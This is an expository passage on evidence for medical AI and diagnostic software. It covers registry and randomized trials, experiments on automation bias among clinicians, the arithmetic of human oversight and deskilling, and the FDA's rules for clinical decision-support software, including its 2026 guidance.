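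Later researchers turned to registries, which link women's mammograms to any cancer diagnosed afterwards and so include cancers that both radiologist and computer missed. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted the software. Radiologists at those seven recalled more healthy women and ordered more biopsies, with no clear increase in the cancers they found. Constance Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2015 with digital mammograms. Accuracy was no better with the software, and radiologists who worked both with and without it detected a smaller share of cancers when they had it.

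Neither team assigned the software at random, so clinics that bought it may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways. Comparing the same radiologist's work with and without the software removes much of that problem. The results also agree with the calculations about false marks, and the two together make it unlikely that the software was helping much in ordinary practice.

Ajay Kohli and Saurabh Jha thought that the software could lull inexperienced readers into a false sense of security, according to a summary in Radiology Business. They also thought it raised too many alarms because it was trained on images with far more cancers than a clinic sees, a base-rate problem. They proposed letting programs find patterns without labeled examples. That remedy looks less persuasive now, because later programs that did well in trials also learned from labeled images.

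### Widespread use before independent tests

Makers of electronic record systems can put a program into hundreds of hospitals by adding it to software the hospitals already have. Epic, the largest American supplier, did this with a model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. The model's formula was proprietary, and few outsiders had tested it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. It missed most of the patients who developed sepsis, set off alerts for many who did not, and was clearly less accurate than Epic had reported.

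Nurses and doctors could ignore any alert, but this did not help the patients the model missed, because there was no alert to reject. Every false alert also took attention that a sicker patient might have needed. Researchers with thousands of records and the final diagnoses could see the fault in the model, but a clinician at the bedside could not.

Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, as Ledley and Lusted would have recommended. The original version also used clinicians' antibiotic orders as an input, so it could appear to predict sepsis that a doctor already suspected. In later tests, researchers have paid more attention to whether the prediction or the doctor's suspicion came first. The 2021 result doesn't show how well the revised model or any other sepsis program performs, so each hospital needs to check its own version.

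Independent evidence of how these systems affect patients is still rare. Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and the medical literature for 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34, or 2.5 percent, were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, and three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

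These numbers measure how much evidence is missing, and most of the other 1,354 devices may work well. A search can also miss a trial that does not name the device. Not every device needs a trial with deaths as the outcome. A careful comparison with expert measurements may be enough for a program that measures the volume of a heart chamber, but it is not enough for a program that decides which patient a doctor sees first.

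Lunde blames financial incentives, clearance on the basis of similarity to an earlier device, and the difficulty of running trials at many hospitals. The size of such trials is a large part of the difficulty. Suppose that two women in every 1,000 develop a breast cancer between one screening and the next, and that a program would prevent a fifth of these, bringing the rate down to 1.6. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each group in the trial needs about

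(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0020 + 0.0016) ÷ (0.0020 − 0.0016)² ≈ 176,000 women.

Few companies will pay for that if they can sell the device without it.

### Randomized trials with current programs

In the Swedish MASAI trial, investigators randomly assigned women who came for screening either to standard double reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with lower scores, and two read those with the highest, with the program's marks to help them.

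In the early reports, more cancers were detected in the AI group, with much less reading and no large rise in false alarms. These reports did not show whether the extra cancers mattered, since screening can also find tumours that would never have caused trouble. The latest results, published in 2026, addressed this by counting interval cancers, which are found between screenings and are often more aggressive. The trial tested only whether these would be more common in the AI group by more than a margin set in advance, and they were not.

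This is much stronger evidence than the registry studies gave against the older software, because random assignment makes the two groups alike except in how radiologists read their films. The trial also returns to a proposal that advocates of computer-aided detection made in the 1990s, that a program replace the second reader. The radiologists in the trial were used to screening and worked in a country with organized double reading. An American clinic, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, would have no second reading to save, so any benefit would have to come from something else. The trial also did not test what happens if nobody reads the low-risk films.

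In 2025 Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI reported a study of AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI language model. It reviewed the clinician's notes during the visit and stayed in the background unless it detected a possible mistake. For a serious concern, it showed a red warning that the clinician had to view before continuing, but the clinician still made the decision. AI Consult resembles the critic that Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits proposed in 1987, except that it interrupts during the visit.

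Some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed the records from a sample of visits and found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Patients' reports of their recovery did not clearly differ between the two groups, which is not surprising because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway.

The physicians who judged the visits saw only the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write down a missing symptom or test will make the notes look better even if the care is the same. Structured forms posed a similar problem in 1986. The clinics also had to coach staff to act on the warnings, which staff had often ignored early on, so the benefit came from the tool and the coaching together. OpenAI's part in the study is another reason for researchers with no commercial interest in the tool to repeat it.

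### Testing the doctor's check itself

In nearly all of these studies, researchers varied whether the doctor had a program and left the doctor in charge. The results show whether doctors do better with a program. The usual kinds of study differ in how much evidence they provide on the separate question of whether adding a doctor improves on the program alone.

A before-and-after study measures the combined effect of everything that changed when the program was introduced and in the years around it. Adams and colleagues could show that fewer appendixes perforated, but not how many perforations were avoided because doctors accepted good advice and how many because they rejected bad advice. They could have come closer to separating the two by recording each doctor's opinion of every patient before and after the doctor saw the computer's answer.

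Registries and hospital records can cover far more patients, and are the best place to look for rare harms and for programs that have become outdated. Researchers can use them to judge oversight only if they contain the program's answer, the doctor's decision and a later reference diagnosis, including for cases the program got right. Without those cases, as with the Swedish electrocardiograms, researchers can count the program's errors that doctors caught or missed, but not the correct answers that doctors changed to wrong ones. Even complete records do not show what doctors would have decided alone, unless the hospital asks some of them to write down their own reading before they see the computer's.

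A randomized trial can settle which arrangement is better for patients, but only among those it compares. To test whether a doctor's check helps patients, researchers would have to use the same program in both groups and require a doctor's confirmation in only one. In screening, they could randomly assign the mammograms with the lowest risk scores to one radiologist or to none. MASAI took a step in this direction by reducing two readers to one. Removing the last reader would be a bigger step, because investigators would learn of a missed cancer only when the woman found a lump or came back for her next screening.

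## Experiments on whether clinicians catch the computer's errors

Hospital records rarely show what a doctor would have decided without the computer, so researchers use experiments to find out. They collect cases with a known reference diagnosis, ask clinicians to judge them with and without the computer's advice, and deliberately make some of the advice wrong. Clinicians who do worse with wrong advice than with none show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms: errors of commission, in which a clinician follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the machine did not prompt them.

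The readings without advice are essential because clinicians also make mistakes on their own. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of breast imaging, counted it as automation bias whenever a resident (a doctor in specialist training) gave the same wrong answer as the AI. Some residents might have given that answer anyway, and only readings without the AI can show how many.

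Researchers plant far more errors than a good program makes, because a handful would be too few to analyse. Their results therefore estimate how clinicians respond to an error, not how many errors reach patients. A clinician who sees an error in every third case may also become more suspicious than she would in a clinic where the program is nearly always right.

### Wrong readings on electrocardiograms

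Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, asked residents to read electrocardiograms with and without the computer's printed interpretation. The residents were more accurate overall with the printout. When the printout was wrong, however, they agreed with it about two-thirds of the time. Without seeing it, they reached the same wrong conclusion about a third of the time, so the printout accounts for only about half of the agreement.

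A wrong printout can also change the treatment a doctor recommends without changing how the doctor reads the electrocardiogram. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents read the same electrocardiogram, some of them with an erroneous computer interpretation. The two groups interpreted the tracing similarly, but 30 percent of the residents with the wrong printout recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10 percent of the others. Among residents who thought the tracing showed ischemia (heart muscle short of blood), 54 percent of those with the wrong printout recommended the procedure, compared with 25 percent of those without it.

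The experiment used only one electrocardiogram, so the size of the effect may be peculiar to that case. Still, a hospital that checked only whether its doctors had corrected the printed reading would have missed this harm. The printout may have made residents surer of what they already suspected. Radiology residents described something similar in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of mammography. When they changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

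### Missing marks on mammograms

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied errors of omission. They gave 20 British film readers 60 sets of mammograms with a commercial program's marks. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the team chose the cases so that the program missed 20 of the 30. It marked nothing on nine of the 20 and only the wrong places on the other 11.

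The readers recalled 52 percent of the women with cancer. The team had not planned to test readers without the program, but this result was so low that they asked 19 other readers to judge the same films unaided. Those readers recalled 68 percent of these women.

| Cancers in the test set | Recalled by readers with the program | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Program marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
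| Program marked only other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Program marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |

The readers with the program did worse even on the cancers it had marked correctly, where it is unlikely to have misled them. The researchers recruited the second group, who read without the program, after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random, and the second group may have been more willing to recall women. That group also recalled more healthy women, 14 percent against 10, though neither this difference nor the one on correctly marked cancers was statistically significant. If the nine-point gap in the first row comes from the readers and not the program, the program's effect shrinks to about four points for cancers with misplaced marks and 16 points for cancers with no marks. The evidence that readers relied on the absence of marks is therefore much stronger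 than the evidence that misplaced marks distracted them.

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Leaving them out narrowed the overall gap only from 16 points to 12.

The readers may have searched the unmarked films less carefully, or they may have noticed a lesion and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* offers some support for the second explanation, since participants in one of its experiments more often mistook a cancer for a benign mass when the computer's cue was wrong. The same laboratory has found this effect in only some of its experiments.

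Readers had some reason to trust that an unmarked case was healthy. All 20 had taken part in an earlier trial of the program, in which each set of 60 cases had only one or two unmarked cancers and between six and 11 unmarked healthy cases. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a missing mark may be rational. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, nearly every unmarked mammogram is normal, so a reader who relaxes when she sees no marks will seldom be wrong, though the program gives her no help with the few cancers it leaves unmarked.

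Ten of the 20 readers later filled out a questionnaire. Five thought the marks were more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer seemed distracting, even though the program now missed two-thirds of the cancers. A hospital therefore cannot count on its doctors to notice when a program gets worse, let alone report it to the makers.

### Whether experience protects doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experienced radiologists were harder to mislead. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

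*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) used false alarms instead. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI program and once without.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, correct suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans called unremarkable, no AI | Same brain scans, false AI finding |
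|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. On mammograms, even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the computer's suggestion was wrong. On brain scans, the most experienced readers rated the same share of scans unremarkable with or without false findings from the computer. But each group in the brain study had only three readers and ten scans with false findings, too few to show that such errors don't affect experts.

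The mammography figures exaggerate the harm of wrong advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study could compare wrong advice only with correct advice, and not with unaided reading. If the most experienced radiologists would have rated 70 percent of the mammograms correctly unaided, about 12 points of their 37-point drop in accuracy would be the benefit of correct advice, and only 25 the harm of wrong advice. A BI-RADS rating is also partly a matter of opinion, and an expert may accept a neighbouring category that she would not have chosen herself.

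*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees more often agree with wrong AI outputs. This is a problem for hospitals because these doctors most need the program's help.

### Explanations as a safeguard

An explanation might protect a doctor from a program's error if it showed that the program had relied on the wrong information. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. Six of the cases came with an AI model's predictions, and the researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of these, according to AHRQ PSNet's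 *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to also receive explanations and 231 to receive none. Each explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray showing which areas had influenced the model. One biased model tended to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density.

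Clinicians were about 73 percent accurate without AI, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them, while a biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reports that explanations recovered 2.3 of those lost points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

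A heatmap over the bones is a poor warning because it only helps a clinician who realises that thin bones suggest old age and that the model is treating old age as evidence of pneumonia. A sentence saying "this prediction relies mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one. Its results are therefore evidence against this kind of image explanation more than against explanations in general.

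By a rough estimate from these figures, a model without explanations does more harm than good once more than about 20 percent of its predictions are biased, because 0.8 × 2.9 is close to 0.2 × 11.3. With explanations, the threshold is about 33 percent. Explanations may therefore widen the margin for error somewhat even if they do not let clinicians spot a biased model, but the improvement is too uncertain for a hospital to rely on.

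### Doctors, language models and both together

The reasons a language model gives are easier to read than a heatmap, but they can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong support lowered accuracy significantly below the level without AI. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10 percent cannot increase tenfold. Someone who is right half the time without AI would then be right 91 percent of the time with correct support.

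One trial in working clinics was more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who worked without it, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the doctors would have caught a serious mistake. Similar notes could also mean that they ignored the chatbot or that its assessments usually matched their own.

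To find out what the doctor adds, researchers also need to test the model by itself. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarizes a 2024 randomized trial that included this test. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent among those with a language model and 74 percent among those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

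The physicians therefore had access to better answers but gained almost nothing from them, much as Meehl would have predicted. But the scoring probably favored the model, because it gave credit for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis and for naming the next tests, which a model writes out in full but a doctor short of time may think of without writing down. The physicians also had to decide what to ask, and a narrow question will not produce the full analysis for which the model was scored.

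In later experiments, doctors have used the model as they work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a program that listened to a simulated consultation and made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions. It cites earlier trials that found a modest improvement with GPT-4 in patient care tasks, and perhaps larger benefits when doctors also receive training in AI. The experiment also found a sign of overreliance. Early advice can prompt a useful question, but it can also stop doctors from forming their own opinion.

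### The arithmetic of oversight

A clinician who checks a program corrects some of its errors and spoils some of its correct answers. Let *e* be the program's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that clinicians correct, and *w* the share of its correct answers that they wrongly override. The final error rate is then

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*.

In a hypothetical example, a program errs in 10 percent of cases, and clinicians correct 60 percent of its errors but wrongly override 8 percent of its correct answers. The final error rate is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 11.2 percent, which is higher than the program's error rate alone. If clinicians wrongly override only 2 percent of its correct answers, the rate falls to 5.8 percent.

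Checking reduces errors only if *w* is less than *e* × *c* ÷ (1 − *e*). That limit falls as the program improves. In the next table, whose numbers are also invented, the clinicians always correct 60 percent of the program's errors and wrongly override 2 percent of its correct answers.

| Error rate, program alone | Error rate with clinicians checking | Wrong overrides at which checking stops helping |
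|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6% | 15% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

Clinicians halve the errors when they review a poor program's answers, but with the same skill they more than double the errors of an excellent program. This is because the excellent program makes few errors for them to correct, and there are many more correct answers that they can wrongly change.

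Most experiments with planted errors concentrate on the share of the computer's errors that clinicians correct. A hospital that knows only this share can't tell whether checking helps, because clinicians may also change correct reports. The Swedish primary care doctors mentioned earlier corrected 53 percent of the computer's wrong readings of heart rhythm, and 9 percent of its reports were wrong. Their checking would have done more harm than good if they had also changed more than about 5 percent of the correct reports, but nobody measured how many of those they changed.

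The formula counts all errors equally, so it is a reason to remove the clinicians' check only when the errors they correct and the errors they introduce do similar harm. In the first example, clinicians correct six errors per 100 cases and introduce about seven. If the six are missed cancers and the seven are unnecessary scans, most patients would want the clinicians to keep checking.

### Loss of skill

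Clinicians may also correct a smaller share of errors over time if they rely on the program and get out of practice. A Polish study published in 2025 looked for this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in colonoscopies without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced an AI detection program and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

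The study was observational and compared two periods, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed along with the technology. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) advises caution about the result for this reason. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the program, and then take it away from those who had it.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed the same 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used a detection program, also without randomization. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm across 5,013 colonoscopies.

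| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before the program | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the inexperienced doctors lost the program, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between individual doctors (odds ratio 1.03, 95 percent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Neither ratio adjusts for differences between the patients. In the inexperienced group's overall rate, more than half of the improvement seems to remain, but the three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, compared with 299 of 678 in the first. That change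 alone would have put the group's rate at about 36 percent, even if every doctor had gone back to exactly the original rate.

The fall in the Polish study corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just outside both intervals. The Norwegian results are therefore hard to reconcile with a loss of skill that large, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian results do not rule out a smaller loss, and the doctors used the program for an average of only about 130 colonoscopies each. Trainees should also improve over 17 months of practice, so a flat result may mean that the program hindered their learning.

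### Remedies that researchers have tried

One remedy is for the doctor to record her own diagnosis before seeing the program's. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this on mammograms. Participants who searched each image before seeing the computer's cues missed fewer cancers overall, and raised no more false alarms, than those who saw the cues from the start. They also did better than participants who could choose whether to look at the cues.

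When the cue was correct, however, participants who searched first missed 11 percent of the cancers, compared with 6 percent for those who saw the cue at once. If that difference held for a program that correctly marks 90 of every 100 cancers, searching first would cause readers to miss four or five more of those 90. To be worthwhile, it would have to help them catch at least as many more of the other ten. Searching first therefore suits an unreliable program better than a very good one.

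Telling doctors about a program's uncertainty has had mixed results. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists took the program's stated false-alarm rate into account when it flagged a mammogram but not when it cleared one. Ignoring the rate matters less after a clear result. If the false-alarm rate rises from 10 to 50 percent and nothing else changes, the odds of cancer after a flag fall to a fifth of what they were, while the odds after a clear result rise only 1.8 times. A radiologist looking at a cleared mammogram mainly needs to know what share of cancers the program misses.

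Another way to show uncertainty is to offer several diagnoses. In *The role of computerized diagnostic proposals*, 30 doctors training in cardiology and other specialties read 100 electrocardiograms three times: without advice, with one suggested diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and with four suggestions. Their accuracy rose with a single correct suggestion, fell with a single wrong one, and rose with the list of four. To choose from a list, a doctor has to look at the tracing again.

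Training on the program's failures also seems to help, if it covers the right failures. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found a benefit from telling people that the computer can be wrong. Alberdi's readers had learned how often the program placed marks, seen examples of unsuitable ones, and heard that they should look at the films first. But this training covered false marks, and the readers later missed cancers the program had not marked.

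*Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, reports that participants in flight simulations relied less on faulty automation when they were held responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Teaching them about automation bias and urging them to verify the system also helped, but having two people in the crew did not. Responsibility may work less well in a clinic, where a doctor often has no quick way to verify the program's answer. It could even make doctors defer to the program more, if they expect more blame for a mistake made against its advice than for one made by following it.

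## Laws, official guidance and liability: who answers for the conclusion

How much blame a doctor should expect depends on the law. Under American law, clinicians also take the regulator's place in checking some programs. A program does not count as a medical device if its maker intends clinicians to review its recommendations for themselves and it meets three other conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then does not examine it before doctors use it. This arrangement took about thirty years to develop, and several people who built diagnostic programs helped shape it.

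### From competent human intervention to local oversight

Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST's builders, wrote *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs* with a philosopher and a lawyer (Miller, Schaffner and Meisel, 1985). They asked who should use a medical program and when, what legal status its advice has, and how regulators, physicians and patients could tell whether it is safe. They thought few if any of these questions had definitive answers yet.

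A diagnostic program's legal status matters because the law treats careless services and faulty products differently. A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the patient must show that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. A diagnostic program is a product when a hospital buys it, but the advice it gives resembles a service. Lawyers in the 1980s mostly expected courts to apply negligence rules, which tend to make the doctor the focus of the case.

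A doctor could face a lawsuit for never consulting a computer program, as well as for following or overriding one. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely warned in *Computers in medicine* (1989) that a physician might be liable for not using an accessible technology that would have reduced the patient's risk, even if few other doctors used it.

The FDA, meanwhile, had to decide which programs to regulate. In a draft policy of the late 1980s, it proposed to exempt expert systems "intended to involve competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs" (quoted in *Genetic database software as medical devices*). Its example was a system whose output clinicians could check and interpret using their own judgment and experience. The FDA thus assumed that clinicians would have the skill to recognize a mistake and the time to act on it. It never finalized the policy, and it withdrew the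 draft in 2005.

In mid-1996 the FDA reopened the discussion of how to regulate clinical software, and a consortium of informatics, library, nursing and medical organizations replied. Its report, *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems* (Miller and Gardner, 1997), proposed four categories of risk and four matching levels of oversight. Hospitals would oversee most clinical software themselves, and developers would adopt a code of good business practices. The FDA, whose budget was too small to regulate everything, would concentrate on systems that combined the highest clinical risk with little opportunity for competent human intervention.

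Local oversight has an advantage, because a hospital can test a program on its own patients and discover that the program's base rates are wrong for them. But many hospitals have nobody who could run a test like the one the University of Michigan ran on Epic's sepsis model. The consortium's members also included people who built and sold clinical software and had an interest in light regulation.

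### The four criteria of 2016

Congress wrote a version of the idea into the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
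2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

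Under the fourth criterion, the maker must intend the software to make independent review possible. Congress did not require anyone to show that clinicians actually carry out the review.

The FDA has changed its account of what independent review requires. In an early draft of its guidance, which *Genetic database software* also quotes, it wanted the user to be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software. A program that finds a pattern no radiologist can see would fail that test. The current guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), asks instead for enough information to judge the recommendation. The FDA recommends that makers tell clinicians:

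- what the software is for, and which patients and users it suits;
- what information it needs, and of what quality;
- in plain language, how they developed it, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies;
- for each patient, which relevant facts it used and which were missing or unexpected.

A maker can do most of this for a neural network. The third item is close to the published evidence of how well a tool works that Lysaght and her colleagues wanted. The fourth would help the doctor in the earlier tuberculosis example only if the program disclosed that it had never received the patient's old film. The FDA also wants the doctor to be able to see how the logic applied to this patient, but it doesn't ask for a true trace like MYCIN's. A language model's plausible justification might therefore satisfy a reader of the guidance even if the reasons it gave did not produce the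 answer.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its revised guidance on January 6, 2026, without seeking public comment, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). The agency had previously held that software fails the third criterion if it gives one specific diagnosis or treatment, because a single answer directs the doctor's judgment instead of supporting it. The FDA still reads the law this way, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria.

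Lawyers differ on how much this matters. Another article in the National Law Review (2026) says the FDA has loosened positions it staunchly defended a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The change is narrow on paper, but its effect depends on who decides that only one option is appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that developers have to evaluate this themselves, which leaves the scope of the leniency open.

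In one of the FDA's examples, a program may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the FDA gives no figure. Suppose a maker sets the minimum probability for showing a single diagnosis at 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1 in favor of the leading disease. Even if the program's probabilities are accurate, up to 50 of every 1,000 patients who get a single answer will have something else, and their doctors will see no alternative on the screen. At a hospital where the other diseases are four times as common relative to the leading one, odds of 19 to 1 become 19 to 4, a probability of 83 percent. The program would still show one diagnosis there, although about one in six patients at that minimum would have a different disease.

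The leniency is also less secure than an exemption. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA has said only that it does not intend to act. A later administration could reverse that position without Congress.

The FDA also removed time pressure from its explanation of the third criterion, then reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete references it had overlooked. Time pressure still matters under the fourth criterion. In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet that criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and because automation bias increases in such situations. This exception is sensible, since a busy doctor cannot review the software as thoroughly as a regulator can.

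But the FDA does not say how urgent a decision has to be to rule out the leniency. Software that predicts future risk of a heart attack or stroke may benefit from it, while software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours may not. A maker whose program predicts the risk over the next week has to guess. In its examples, the FDA also still says that some urgent programs fail "Criterion 3 or 4", without making clear which.

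### Three old programs under the new test

None of the three programs below faced these criteria when its builders wrote it, but they show how the criteria work.

| Criterion | MYCIN | Abdominal pain program | Electrocardiogram reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 2. Medical information | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 3. Recommendations, not directives | Doubtful | Passes if it lists several diseases | Fails |
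| 4. Independent review | Probably fails, because the infections are urgent | Doubtful | Cannot change the result |
| Likely outcome | Device | Uncertain | Device |

MYCIN passes the first two criteria because it worked from findings that a doctor typed in, but recommending a single treatment makes the third harder to meet. One of the FDA's examples of leniency is similar software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But the leniency applies only if a single option is appropriate, and the specialists who judged MYCIN's advice often disagreed about what was appropriate.

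MYCIN showed its steps better than almost any later program, though not the medical reasons behind its rules. It would still probably fail independent review, because bacterial meningitis can kill within hours and a doctor can't spend much of that time typing WHY to call up explanations. A version that advised on changing the drugs two days later, after the laboratory had identified the organism, might pass. So the law could treat the same rules and explanations differently depending on when the doctor consults them.

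The abdominal pain program also used a doctor's own findings, and it could print a probability for each disease. Its makers could easily have met the FDA's request for a description of their data, and a surgeon who read that description could have asked whether her own patients resembled those in the data. It is less certain that every user would have had time to read it. A surgeon who plans to examine the patient again in three hours has time, but a junior doctor deciding at night whether to call her may not. The FDA is lenient toward advice on chronic back pain but not toward advice on acute back pain from an emergency, which suggests that it would regulate a program for sudden abdominal pain. A maker could improve its chances of avoiding regulation by describing the program as a reminder of possible diagnoses rather than a guide to whether to operate that night.

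Electrocardiogram reading is the clearest case because the FDA explicitly classifies software that analyzes the waveform to detect atrial fibrillation as a device. The software is a device even if a cardiologist checks every report and the tracing is on the same page as the computer's conclusion, which gives her better material for an independent review than either of the other programs did. Software that takes her signed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and lists treatments in order of priority can fall outside the device definition. American patients get both FDA regulation and a doctor's review when software reads the tracing, which is reassuring because less experienced doctors often accept the computer's errors.

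The criteria therefore depend heavily on the kind of data a program uses. A language model that reads a typed case history and lists possible diagnoses may fall outside the FDA's control, but one that reads the patient's X-ray does not. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market in September 2026 used generative AI in a regulated way, so doctors who ask a language model for a diagnosis are using a product that the FDA has not reviewed for that purpose.

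### Software that diagnoses without a clinician's reading

A maker that wants to leave the clinician out has to convince the regulator instead. The maker of IDx-DR, a program for diabetic eye disease, was the first to do so, in 2018. A member of a clinic's staff photographs the patient's retinas, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. IDx-DR could not have qualified for the exemption, because it analyzes an image and replaces a clinician's judgment.

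According to *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, the FDA required the software's maker to provide a training program that included instructions for taking good images. The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so it cannot oversee how clinics train their staff. But it can attach conditions to the product, and here it used that power to control how images were taken, the step where a person could most easily spoil the result.

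The company said it would accept liability for the program's diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems should do both. This seems fair, because a family doctor who has not read the image, and may not be able to, has no way to catch a mistake.

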